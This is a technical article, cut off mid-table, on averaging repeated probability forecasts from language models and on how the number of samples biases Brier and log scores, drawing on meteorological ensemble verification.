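# Averaging Sampled Probability Forecasts from Language Models under Proper Scoring Rules

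## Sampled probabilities and the rules that score them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and researchers now ask large language models for them too. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually picking each token partly at random, so it can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Evaluators often ask several times, average the answers and score the average against what happened. The score then depends partly on how many times they asked. Meteorologists met the same problem earlier because they also make forecasts by running a model many times.

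In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran an agent (a language model that can search the web and call other tools) five times on the same question. The agent had to forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming that January. Every run began at 0.5, and the final forecasts averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.20. One run dropped to 0.05 after its first search, jumped to 0.65 when the agent found the executive order, and stayed there through several fruitless searches. It ended at 0.28 after the agent first gave weight, at the last step, to the fact that the site uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. The site did not show the new name in time.

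An evaluator has to choose which number to score. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, which here is 0, the average forecast of 0.57 gets a penalty of 0.325 and the sceptical run gets 0.078. Scoring the five runs separately and averaging their penalties gives about 0.36. All three calculations are correct for the same agent on the same question.

### From several samples to one probability

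A sample is one independent run of the model on a question, and k is the number of samples per question. There are two common ways to get a single probability from these k samples.

In the first, each sample ends in a stated probability, which the model writes as its forecast. The evaluator averages these: p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_k)/k. Murphy's agent does this by default, with k = 5.

In the second, each sample ends in a yes or no, and the forecast is the vote share, the fraction of the k samples that say yes. Vote shares suit models that answer questions readily but state probabilities badly. However, they discard how confident each run is, which can make the forecast too extreme. Suppose five runs would state probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80, which average 0.66. If the same runs had to answer yes or no, and each picked the more likely answer, all five would say yes and the vote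 share would be 1. A vote share estimates θ, the rate at which the model answers yes, and θ need not equal the chance of the event.

Agreement between runs is still informative. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test of looking up and combining facts. Accuracy was 82–87% where a model took at most two distinct sequences of actions over its ten runs, and 41–65% where it took four or more. Inconsistency is therefore a usable warning sign, but that is weaker than a calibrated probability (one where events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time).

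A vote share is a mean of zeros and ones, so general results about means of samples cover both methods. It also resembles a weather ensemble, the set of model runs from which meteorologists derive a forecast, more closely than an average of stated probabilities does. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that each member of an ensemble represents one of several equally plausible courses of the weather. A yes-or-no sample is likewise a possible outcome, while a stated probability is already a forecast.

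Random token choice is the most obvious reason samples differ, but there are others. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, lists several on the provider's side: nondeterministic servers, the grouping of requests into batches, and differences between endpoints that offer the same model. Small early differences then grow. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) documents, across 30 runs per configuration, that the same model can follow different lines of reasoning to different answers on the same task. Its score distributions overlap so much that comparing one run of each system can reverse a ranking. Search also adds variation, because a different query returns different evidence. In Mehta's data, the runs most often diverged at the second step.

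How much the samples differ depends on the whole set-up. On market questions (those taken from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites), one of Murphy's agents had an average standard deviation between runs of 0.094. This fell to 0.030 when the agent kept a running summary of its evidence together with a current probability. At the quiet end, *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) called a model three times for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance in its forecasts lay between responses, leaving only about 4% for repeated calls. (A share like that depends on how varied the responses are, so it doesn't show that repeated calls differed little in absolute terms.)

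Two quantities describe this behaviour on a given question. The limit forecast, μ, is the value the average approaches as the number of samples grows. The run-to-run variance, σ², is the variance of single samples around μ. For vote shares, μ is θ. Both quantities depend on the model and its prompt, tools and settings, so changing the search engine, for example, may change them.

### The Brier score and the log score

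Let y be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², and the score over N questions is the mean. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), observed that people had argued for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Some papers sum the squared error over all possible answers, as in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting agents. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no question gets twice the score it has here.

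The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is −ln p if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0. Meteorologists also call it the Ignorance score. Lower is again better, although some papers flip the sign. The log score penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30. Raising the forecast to 0.99 increases the Brier score only to 0.98 but doubles the log score to 4.61.

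Both are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the event has probability π and the forecaster reports r. With probability π the event happens and the cost is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − π it doesn't, and the cost is r². The expected score is

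π(1 − r)² + (1 − π)r² = r² − 2πr + π = (r − π)² + π(1 − π).

The second term, π(1 − π), does not contain r, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is a square, which is zero when r = π and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the unique best choice. If π is the forecaster's belief, the same algebra gives the score the forecaster expects.

Hoessly (2025) explains in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that even a perfect forecaster does not score zero. The expected score of a perfect forecast is 0.25 for an event with a chance of one half and 0.09 for one with a chance of one in ten. In Hoessly's simulations with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.167. Missing the true probability π by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever π is, so an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01. A lower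 score on an easier set of questions therefore does not show which model is better.

The table shows the case π = 0.7. Its last column is for the absolute error |r − y|, which the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses as an example of an improper rule.

| Report r | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
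| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 minimizes the expected penalty under both the Brier score and the log score by reporting 0.7. The Brier score gives reports of 0.5 and 0.9 the same expected penalty, because both are 0.2 away from 0.7, whereas the log score penalizes 0.9 more. Under absolute error, the same forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1.

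### Hedging

Forecast verification, the branch of meteorology that checks forecasts against events, calls that last practice hedging. It occurs whenever a forecaster's forecast differs from their judgment, a definition that Wilson and Ebert, of the Canadian and Australian weather services, trace to work by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein in 1967 and by Allan Murphy alone in 1978. In their example, a forecaster believes the probability is 50% but issues 20% in the hope of a better score.

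Hedging here has its technical sense, which covers moving a forecast in either direction: shrinking it towards the middle or the base rate (how often such events happen), or sharpening it towards 0 or 1. In everyday usage, a hedged forecast is one that has moved towards the middle, but the forecaster in Wilson and Ebert's example moved away from it.

In his lecture slides *Playing the score*, Jolliffe compares two positions that Murphy and Epstein discussed. One is that forecasters should state their true beliefs. The other is that forecasters who are scored can and should be expected to do whatever improves their score. These positions conflict under an improper rule, and the main reason for using proper rules is that the same report then satisfies both.

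A language model need not have any wish to play the score for this to matter. Developers choose prompts, settings and training methods by looking at scores, and whatever scores better survives. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, make this point about weather models: a system tuned on a score can improve because its information is better, or because it has drifted towards the behaviour that the score favours. (They would rather drop the word "hedging", since meteorologists now use it in several senses, including the relabelling of forecasts after the outcomes are in.)

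### A promise about one fixed report

The proof above holds each report r fixed and averages over the outcome. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) shows that the guarantee applies to forecasters who report their own subjective probability, but does not formally cover those who ask which direction of error would be safer. Sampled reports also fall outside the proof's setting, because they are random.

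If π is again 0.7, a model whose runs give 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half has a limit forecast that is exactly right. Its expected score from a single run is 0.25, since the table gives 0.25 for both forecasts. A second model that gives 0.6 every time has the wrong limit forecast, but its expected score is lower, at 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Averaging k independent samples brings the first model's expected score down to 0.21 + σ²/k, where σ² = 0.04. The two models tie at four samples, and the first has the lower expected score from five onwards.

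This is consistent with propriety, since for every individual draw, reporting 0.7 would have been better. But propriety does not imply that, among models whose reports vary, the one whose reports vary around the truth gets the best score. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, explain the gap in terms of what goes into the formula. A proper score takes an outcome and a probability distribution, but an ensemble is a handful of random draws, so someone has to decide whether to score the distribution computed from those draws or the one they came from.

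### Three things a score can describe

That decision is the target of the evaluation, meaning what the score is supposed to describe. With language models there are three candidates.

The target may be the score of a single run. This is the natural choice for a user who will ask the model once and act on the answer, for instance because each run involves an hour of searching. *Forecast-Dojo* evaluates agents this way, running each configuration four times per forecast date and giving every run its own Brier score. Extra runs then make the estimate steadier without changing what it estimates. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), one model's Brier score on 965 questions was 0.1655 with one sample per question and 0.1648 with all five samples scored separately, and both figures estimate the same quantity. The median of the five samples is a different forecast, which scored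 0.1610.

The target may instead be the average of k runs, for some particular k. A service that always averages ten runs before publishing a probability should want the score of those averages, random error included, because they are what its customers receive. A score for this target means little unless k is reported with it, since the number of runs can make a sizeable difference. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search scored 0.1517 singly and 0.1417 as the mean of ten. For comparison, the overall gap between that agent and Cassi, a rival system from the public leaderboard, was about 0.015 in Murphy's study, which used different questions. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another search-based system, the Brier score fell sharply between one and five runs but only modestly further by fifteen.

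The target may instead be the limit forecast, which is the one developers usually need. Someone comparing a new prompt on three samples with an old one on twenty wants to know which prompt is better, but raw scores also depend on the number of samples. Siegert and colleagues demonstrate the problem with seasonal temperature forecasts from a European weather model. They added an artificial bias to the forecasts, which should only make them worse. On the ordinary log score, the biased version with more than 20 members still scored better than the unbiased version with fewer than 10. The drawback of this target is that nobody has the limit forecast itself. Siegert and colleagues call the corresponding distribution in weather forecasting a hypothetical concept, since its score can be estimated afterwards but no forecaster can issue it.

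## How the Brier score depends on the number of samples

The model in the earlier example, which gives 0.5 on half its runs and 0.9 on the other half, scores worse than its limit forecast by σ²/k on average. This difference is the finite-sample penalty, the part of the expected score that exists only because k is finite. It arises for any model whose runs vary, and it follows almost directly from the definition of variance.

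### Deriving the penalty

Take one question and hold its outcome y fixed. Each sample has mean μ and variance σ², and the samples are independent of one another. The error of their mean splits into two parts:

p̄ − y = (μ − y) + (p̄ − μ).

The first part is a fixed number, the error of the limit forecast. The second is the random error that remains after averaging. Squaring both sides gives

(p̄ − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2(μ − y)(p̄ − μ) + (p̄ − μ)².

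Now average over all the sets of k samples that the model might have produced. Since p̄ equals μ on average, the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to the variance of p̄. The sum of k independent samples has variance kσ², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. So

E[(p̄ − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²/k.

The mean p̄ is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ, but its score is a biased estimate of μ's score because the Brier score squares the error. Suppose y is 0 and p̄ is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below μ. Then p̄ averages to μ, but its score averages (μ + 0.1)² and (μ − 0.1)², which gives μ² + 0.01 instead of μ².

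If the event has probability π, averaging over the outcome as well gives

(μ − π)² + π(1 − π) + σ²/k.

Only better forecasting can reduce the first term, nothing can reduce the second, and more samples reduce the third. Over a benchmark of N questions, this third term is the average run-to-run variance divided by k. Adding questions doesn't shrink it. With a million questions and one sample on each, an evaluator would know the expected score of a single run very precisely, but that score would still be worse than the limit forecast's by the average σ².

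The derivation also assumes that the samples carry no information about the outcome beyond the question, so that μ and σ² are the same whether y turns out to be 0 or 1. Random token choice satisfies this, and so does a web search if every page it can return existed on the forecast date, because chance then affects only which page a run finds. The assumption fails when a model "forecasts" a past event and a run finds a page written afterwards. Murphy filtered search results to prevent this, but a second language model still flagged 21 of the 1,377 results that reached the agent, including at least one on 14 of the 76 questions with web search. If pages written after the event influence the runs, the average of the runs approaches one value when the event happens and another when it doesn't, so no single μ describes the model.

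### How large the penalty is

For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9 (π = μ = 0.7, σ = 0.2), the expected score falls from 0.25 with one sample to 0.218 with five and 0.21 in the limit. A constant forecast of 50% also scores 0.25, so scoring one run per question would make the model look no better than that constant forecast, even though its limit forecast is exactly right.

The first few samples give most of the improvement. Going from one sample to five removes 80% of σ², and going from five to fifteen removes another 13%. The curve in *AIA Forecaster* has the same shape.

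An agent whose runs vary less can also score better without making better forecasts. The two average standard deviations from Murphy's market questions, 0.094 and 0.030, imply penalties of at least 0.0088 and 0.0009 on a single run. These are lower bounds because the average of squares is never below the square of the average. The steadier agent would therefore score about 0.008 better on single runs even if its limit forecasts were no better. With five runs averaged, the advantage would be under 0.002.

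An evaluator can also use the formula to estimate σ² from the scores at two sample sizes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the Brier score was 0.0100 lower for means of ten forecasts than for single forecasts. If the runs were independent, that difference equals 0.9σ², so σ² averages about 0.011, the limit forecasts would score about 0.1406, and the means of ten would score only about 0.001 worse than that.

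The same arithmetic separates random from systematic error in other squared measures. The paper also checked whether the probabilities for an event and for its negation were consistent, and averaging ten runs cut the squared inconsistency from 0.0468 to 0.0112. Purely random inconsistency would have fallen to 0.0047. Solving for the two parts gives a systematic part of about 0.007, which no number of runs would remove. For sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, the squared error fell only from 0.224 to 0.176, so most of it, about 0.17, is systematic error that recurs in every run.

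Sampling yes-or-no votes adds a larger penalty than sampling stated probabilities. A vote with yes rate θ has variance θ(1 − θ), so with θ = π = 0.7 the variance is 0.21, about five times the 0.04 of the stated probabilities. The expected score is 0.42 for one vote and 0.231 for ten, and it takes six votes to beat a constant forecast of 50%. A single vote gives a forecast of 0 or 1, so its expected Brier score is the error rate, which is the probability that the vote is no and the event happens (0.7 × 0.3) plus the probability that the vote is yes and it doesn't (0.3 × 0.7).

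Stated probabilities with mean μ have variance at most μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of votes with the same mean. This holds because p² is at most p for any p between 0 and 1, so the average of p² is at most μ and the variance is at most μ − μ². The variance equals this bound only when every forecast is exactly 0 or 1.

### The score of the average and the average of the scores

An evaluator with k samples can average them and score the result, or score each one and average the scores. The two procedures give different numbers, and the gap between them has an exact form. Write each sample's error as (p̄ − y) + (p_i − p̄), square it and average over the k samples. The deviations from p̄ sum to zero, so the cross term disappears:

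(1/k) Σ(p_i − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/k) Σ(p_i − p̄)².

For any k forecasts, independent or not, the average of their Brier scores equals the Brier score of their average plus their variance. On Murphy's WorldAtlas question, the average score of the five forecasts is about 0.36 and the score of their average is 0.325. The difference is their variance, roughly 0.04.

For independent samples, the expected spread is (1 − 1/k)σ². Adding this to the σ²/k term in the score of the average gives σ². The average of the scores therefore includes the full run-to-run variance however many samples the evaluator draws, because each score comes from a single run.

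Because the spread can't be negative, the mean never scores worse than its samples do on average. More generally, this holds because squared error is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a forecaster who says 100% half the time and 0% the other half. That forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while a steady 50% gets 0.25.

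Murphy uses Jensen's inequality to prove that averaging helps, and adds that a single run can still beat the mean by chance, as the sceptical run did on the WorldAtlas question. Murphy's proof compares the mean of k runs with single runs, but applying the inequality again shows that k runs are at least as good in expectation as k − 1. Leaving out each of the k samples in turn gives k averages of k − 1 samples each. The mean of these averages is p̄, so p̄ scores no worse than they do on average. The argument needs the plain mean of the probabilities, and Murphy points out that it doesn't carry over to averages of log-odds, because the Brier score is not convex on that scale.

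*AIA Forecaster* states the inequality in a form that exaggerates the benefit of averaging. The left side scores the average forecast against the average outcome, which is π. The right side is the expected score of one run. With π = μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25. Averaging forecasts can remove only 0.04 of this gap. The other 0.21 is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is missing from the left side because the formula averages the outcome too.

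Extra runs also make a benchmark result more precise, which is easy to confuse with the penalty because both involve dividing by the number of runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from sampling the model. Scoring K runs separately and averaging the scores divides the prediction variance by K without changing the expected score, whereas averaging the forecasts before scoring changes the expected score.

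### Samples that share a context

Suppose an evaluator runs one web search, pastes the results into the prompt and samples the model ten times. If the search happened to return a misleading article, all ten samples suffer from it. Let ρ be the correlation between any two samples, taken over repetitions of the whole procedure, search included. The variance of the sum of k samples now contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the penalty

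ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

The first part does not depend on k, so averaging more samples does not reduce it. With ρ = 0.5, ten samples are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than two (in general, 1/ρ). The table gives expected scores for π = μ = 0.7, with σ = 0.2 for the stated probabilities.

| Samples k | Stated probabilities, independent | Stated probabilities, ρ = 0.5 | Votes, independent |
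|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0.231 |
| 50 | 0.211 | 0.230 | 0.214 |
| Limit | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.210 |

The shared part of the variance counts toward the penalty if the evaluator is measuring the whole system, including the search. If the evaluator instead treats the pasted search results as a fixed part of the prompt, the samples are independent around the limit forecast for that prompt, and the penalty is only (1 − ρ)σ²/k. The effect of which results the search happened to return then counts as error in the limit forecast.

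The variance within a batch estimates only (1 − ρ)σ² and leaves out the shared part, ρσ². Ten runs that all relied on the same bad article can therefore agree closely and still be far from the forecast a fresh search would have produced.

Separate searches avoid much of this. Each of Murphy's five runs generates its own queries, and the agents in *AIA Forecaster* search independently, along paths that can diverge widely. If half of a σ² of 0.04 comes from the search, the penalty is 0.022 for ten samples on one search, 0.006 for two samples on each of five searches, and 0.004 for ten samples with a search each.

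The middle arrangement has no single ρ, because samples from the same search resemble each other more than samples from different searches. Weather models can have the same structure. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a report on a machine-learning weather model, keeps the ordinary, uncorrected score because the ensemble combines several random seeds, so its members are not independent draws from one distribution. Its other reason is that users receive the actual ensemble, not an infinite one. With around 50 members, correcting the score makes little difference.

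### What meteorologists worked out for ensembles

The probability from a weather ensemble is usually the share of members that predict an event, so if 14 of 20 members predict rain, the forecast is 70%. Meteorologists had derived how much a limited number of members worsens the Brier score long before anyone sampled language models. Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, studied how the score depends on the number of members. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, connected that work with three later papers and generalized the results.

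Their main formula requires only that the members be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeable members may be correlated if all the correlations are equal. With θ as the probability that a member predicts the event and R as the probability that two different members both do,

expected score with k members = limit score + E(θ − R)/k,

where E averages over forecast occasions. Independent members have R = θ², which turns the second term into the familiar θ(1 − θ)/k. For correlated members θ − R equals (1 − ρ)θ(1 − θ), the part of the penalty that shrinks. The ρσ² part is inside the limit score, so "limit" here means more members of the same correlated kind.

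Ferro and colleagues explain that without exchangeability no general formula exists, because nothing is known about how an additional member would behave. Repeated calls with one prompt are exchangeable, but five calls with five different prompts are not, and neither are calls in which later samples can read earlier ones. Leutbecher (2017) noted in *Ensemble size* that the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was not fully exchangeable either.

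In the slides for *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts*, Ferro relates the size of the penalty to sharpness, the distance of the forecasts from one half. This follows from θ(1 − θ) = 1/4 − (θ − 1/2)². The penalty is largest when the model's probability for an event is one half, and it is zero when all members agree. It doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an evaluator can estimate it from the samples alone, which makes corrected scores possible.

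#### The factor (k + 1)/k

The formula becomes simpler for a perfectly reliable ensemble, one where the event happens with frequency θ whenever the yes rate is θ. The limit score is then the average of θ(1 − θ), and the penalty is that same average divided by k. Adding them gives

expected score with k members = (k + 1)/k × limit score.

The factor is 2 for one member, 1.2 for five, 1.1 for ten and 1.02 for fifty. Going from five members to ten should lower a reliable model's Brier score by about 8%.

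Leutbecher tested the factor on real forecasts from a 200-member ECMWF ensemble from summer 2016. The test used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the squared errors over all possible thresholds. Fifty members scored about 2% worse than an infinite ensemble would have, and 200 members about 0.5% worse, close to what the factor predicts. *How many ensemble members are desirable?* reports that the factor is reasonably accurate for these forecasts even though they are not perfectly reliable.

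Dividing by this factor can fail badly, however, when a model is overconfident. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, proved that the division gives an unbiased estimate of an infinite ensemble's skill when the forecasts are reliable. Tippett then simulated a million forecasts from overconfident and underconfident models. For a very overconfident model, the corrected score was a worse estimate of the limit than the uncorrected score. An overconfident model has a poor limit score and little variation between votes, so the penalty is a smaller share of the total than the factor implies. For example, if π is 0.7 but the model says yes 90% of the time, the formula for independent votes gives a limit score of 0.25, and five votes add 0.09/5 = 0.018. Dividing the total of 0.268 by 1.2 gives 0.223, which is much too low.

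The factor also doesn't apply to stated probabilities, even if the limit forecast is perfectly calibrated. With μ = π = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, the score for one sample is 0.25/0.21 = 1.19 times the limit, while the factor would make it twice the limit. Since σ² can't exceed μ(1 − μ), the factor is the worst case for independent samples around a calibrated limit.

#### Skill and several categories

Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's score divided by that of a reference, usually a forecast that always gives the base rate. A forecast that scores the same as the reference has a skill of zero. In *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores* (2007), Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller built an artificial ensemble with no skill by drawing its members at random at the base rate. Its skill score should have been zero but was negative. The factor implies a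 skill score of −1/k for such an ensemble, or −10% with ten members. A reliable ensemble needs a limit skill of 1/(k + 1) to reach zero, which is 9% for ten members and 50% for one.

Richardson's lecture *Predictability and economic value* states that 30 to 50 ensemble members are enough for most of the available Brier skill, but the number needed depends on the user. Users who can cheaply prevent a large loss should act even when the chance of the event is only a few per cent. Ten members can't express a chance of 3%, and for rare events these users could benefit from several hundred. The Brier score doesn't reflect this benefit well because it is equivalent to spreading users evenly over all ratios of cost to loss.

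When there are several categories and the score sums the squared error over all possible answers, its penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual answers. A model that picks among three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a penalty of (0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16)/k = 0.62/k, on a scale from 0 to 2. Ferro and colleagues also apply the formula to ordered categories, such as cold, normal and warm, by using cumulative probabilities. For the continuous ranked probability score, the penalty is the average absolute difference between two members, divided by 2k.

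### Why small ensembles look overconfident

A calibration plot, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the event happened in each group. Points on the diagonal mean that the forecasts were right on average. Richardson found that a small ensemble tilts the plot clockwise even when the underlying probabilities are perfectly reliable. Events happen less often than forecast when the forecast is high and more often when it is low, which makes the model look overconfident.

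The tilt is regression to the mean. Five yes votes out of five can come from a question with a yes rate of 0.95, or from one with a yes rate of 0.75 and some luck. The average yes rate among questions with five yes votes is therefore below 1, so if yes rates match the true chances, the events happen less than 100% of the time. If the yes rates are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of the event after s yes votes out of k is (s + 1)/(k + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This gives 86% after five yes votes out of five and 14% after none.

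Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derived the slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble should show:

slope = Var(π) / (Var(π) + average of π(1 − π)/k).

Here Var(π) is the variance of the true probabilities across questions. The formula closely matched the slopes fitted to synthetic forecasts that were reliable by construction. In one set of experiments with 200,000 cases, the tilt was pronounced for ensembles of 11 members and weaker for larger ones, although the average forecast was correct at every size. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope for k votes is k/(k + 2), or 0.71 for five votes and 0.83 for ten. The slope is flatter when all the questions have similar probabilities, because sampling error then accounts for more of the differences between forecasts. For averages of stated probabilities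 around a calibrated limit, the run-to-run variance σ² replaces π(1 − π), and the tilt is usually milder.

This unreliability accounts for only part of the penalty. The Brier score divides into a reliability term (the squared gap between forecasts and event frequencies), a resolution term (how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones) and the uncertainty of the events. Ferro and colleagues show that when every question has the same chance, nearly all of the penalty is in the reliability term, provided there are many more questions than members. With chances spread evenly and five votes, the penalty is 0.033, of which 0.010 is unreliability and 0.024 is lost resolution, which relabelling the forecasts can't restore.

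The tilt can also hide real miscalibration. According to *AIA Forecaster*, language models' forecasts tend to be too close to one half, perhaps 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. This makes the slope too steep, and sampling error can offset it by flattening the slope. If the limit forecasts had a slope of 1.2 and sampling error multiplied it by 0.83, the plot would show a slope of about 1.0 and the model would look calibrated.

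## The log score and the problem of zero votes

Averaging samples improves the log score for the same reason that it improves the Brier score. The function −ln p is convex, so if the event happens, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln p̄ ≤ −(1/k) Σ ln p_i.

If the event doesn't happen, the same holds with 1 − p in place of p. The mean of the samples therefore never scores worse than the samples do on average. Murphy also proves this for a score based on the logarithm. The log score is also convex in the log-odds, so the guarantee extends to averages of log-odds, unlike with the Brier score.

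Under the log score, the gain from averaging depends on the outcome. With samples of 0.5 and 0.9, the loss of the mean forecast is lower than the average loss of the two samples by 0.043 if the event happens and by 0.294 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.04 either way.

### The size of the penalty

The log score has no exact formula as simple as the Brier penalty of σ²/k, but there is a useful approximation. Expanding the logarithm around the limit forecast gives

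−ln p̄ ≈ −ln μ − (p̄ − μ)/μ + (p̄ − μ)²/(2μ²).

As with the Brier score, the middle term averages to zero and the squared deviation averages to σ²/k, so when the event happens the penalty is about σ²/(2kμ²). When it doesn't, 1 − μ replaces μ. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

(σ²/2k) × [π/μ² + (1 − π)/(1 − μ)²],

and if μ = π this simplifies to σ²/(2kμ(1 − μ)).

For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9 (μ = π = 0.7, σ = 0.2), the formula gives a penalty of 0.095 for a single run, compared with an exact value of 0.118. With five samples, the two values are 0.019 and 0.021, so the approximation improves as k grows.

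For a calibrated limit forecast, the log penalty is 1/(2μ(1 − μ)) times the Brier penalty, which is a factor of 2 at μ = 0.5 and more elsewhere. Data from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* fit this roughly. For a model trained on the log score, going from one sample to the median of five lowered the log score from 0.517 to 0.505 and the Brier score from 0.1665 to 0.1627. The log score fell about three times as much, which is the ratio the formula gives for limit forecasts near 0.2 or 0.8. (The formula is for means, so it applies only loosely to a median.)

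Unlike the Brier penalty, the log penalty also depends on the event's true probability. If the limit forecast is 0.9 but the event has a 70% chance, the penalty is nearly three times what it would be if the event had a 90% chance, because random error worsens the log score most when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability.

The approximation assumes that p̄ is much closer to μ than μ is to 0 or 1, so it fails when μ is near either end. Suppose a model gives 0.01 on half its runs and 0.09 on the other half. If the event happens, the formula gives a single-run penalty of 0.32, but the actual penalty is 0.51. If some runs give exactly 0 and the event happens, the single-run penalty is infinite.

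### When no sample says yes

Votes are the extreme case, because every vote is 0 or 1. Their variance is θ(1 − θ), so with π = θ the formula reduces to 1/(2k). For ten votes it gives a penalty of 0.05, whereas the true penalty is infinite.

If none of the k votes is yes, the vote share is 0, and if the event then happens, the log score is −ln 0, which is infinite. This has probability π(1 − θ)^k, which is positive when θ and π lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected log score of a raw vote share is infinite for every k. The score is also infinite when all k votes are yes and the event doesn't happen.

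With θ = π = 0.7 and ten votes, about one question in 118 gets an infinite score, nearly always because all ten votes are yes and the event doesn't happen. A benchmark of 500 such questions has about a 99% chance of an infinite mean score, however good the other forecasts are. Averaging stated probabilities is safer because a single sample above zero keeps the score finite if the event happens. For example, four forecasts of 0 and one of 0.05 average 0.01, for a log score of 4.6.

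The same difficulty arises when scientists fit simulation models to data by counting how often a simulated response matches the observed one. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) compare it to losing 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The player can infer that the win rate is probably below 1%, but can't tell whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. That difference hardly affects expected winnings, which are proportional to the win rate, but it changes the logarithm a great deal. Similarly, zero votes determine the limit Brier score fairly well but leave the limit log score almost undetermined.

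### Clipping and smoothing

One fix is clipping, which keeps probabilities away from 0. If the probability given to the outcome that occurred is below 0.001, *Forecast-Dojo* raises it to 0.001, so no forecast can score worse than 6.91.

Whether a clipped log score stays proper depends on what the evaluator clips. If the evaluator clips the whole forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, the rule remains proper but not strictly proper. For an event with a chance of 0.0002, every report from 0 to 0.001 gets the same score, and no other report has a better expected score.

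The log score is not proper if a floor is applied only to the probability given to the actual outcome. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training forecasting agents, gives a counterexample. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and an event's true probability is between 0 and 0.001. If the event happens, a report of 0 and an honest report both get the floor. If it doesn't, the report of 0 gets a perfect score and the honest report doesn't, so reporting 0 has the better expected score. This holds for true probabilities up to about 0.0027. The expected gain is never more than about 0.001 per question, so it should rarely affect a ranking.

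Another fix is to add one imaginary yes vote and one imaginary no vote, so that s yes votes out of k give a forecast of (s + 1)/(k + 2), which is again Laplace's rule of succession. The worst score is then ln(k + 2), or 2.48 for ten votes. The log score remains strictly proper for the smoothed forecast, but a developer can change only the yes rate, and the yes rate with the best expected score is generally not π.

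The choice of repair greatly affects the score. The table gives expected log scores for θ = π = 0.7, where the limit is 0.611 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Votes k | Clipped to 0.001–0.999 | Clipped to 0.01–0.99 | One imaginary vote each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.902 | 1.940 | 0.697 |
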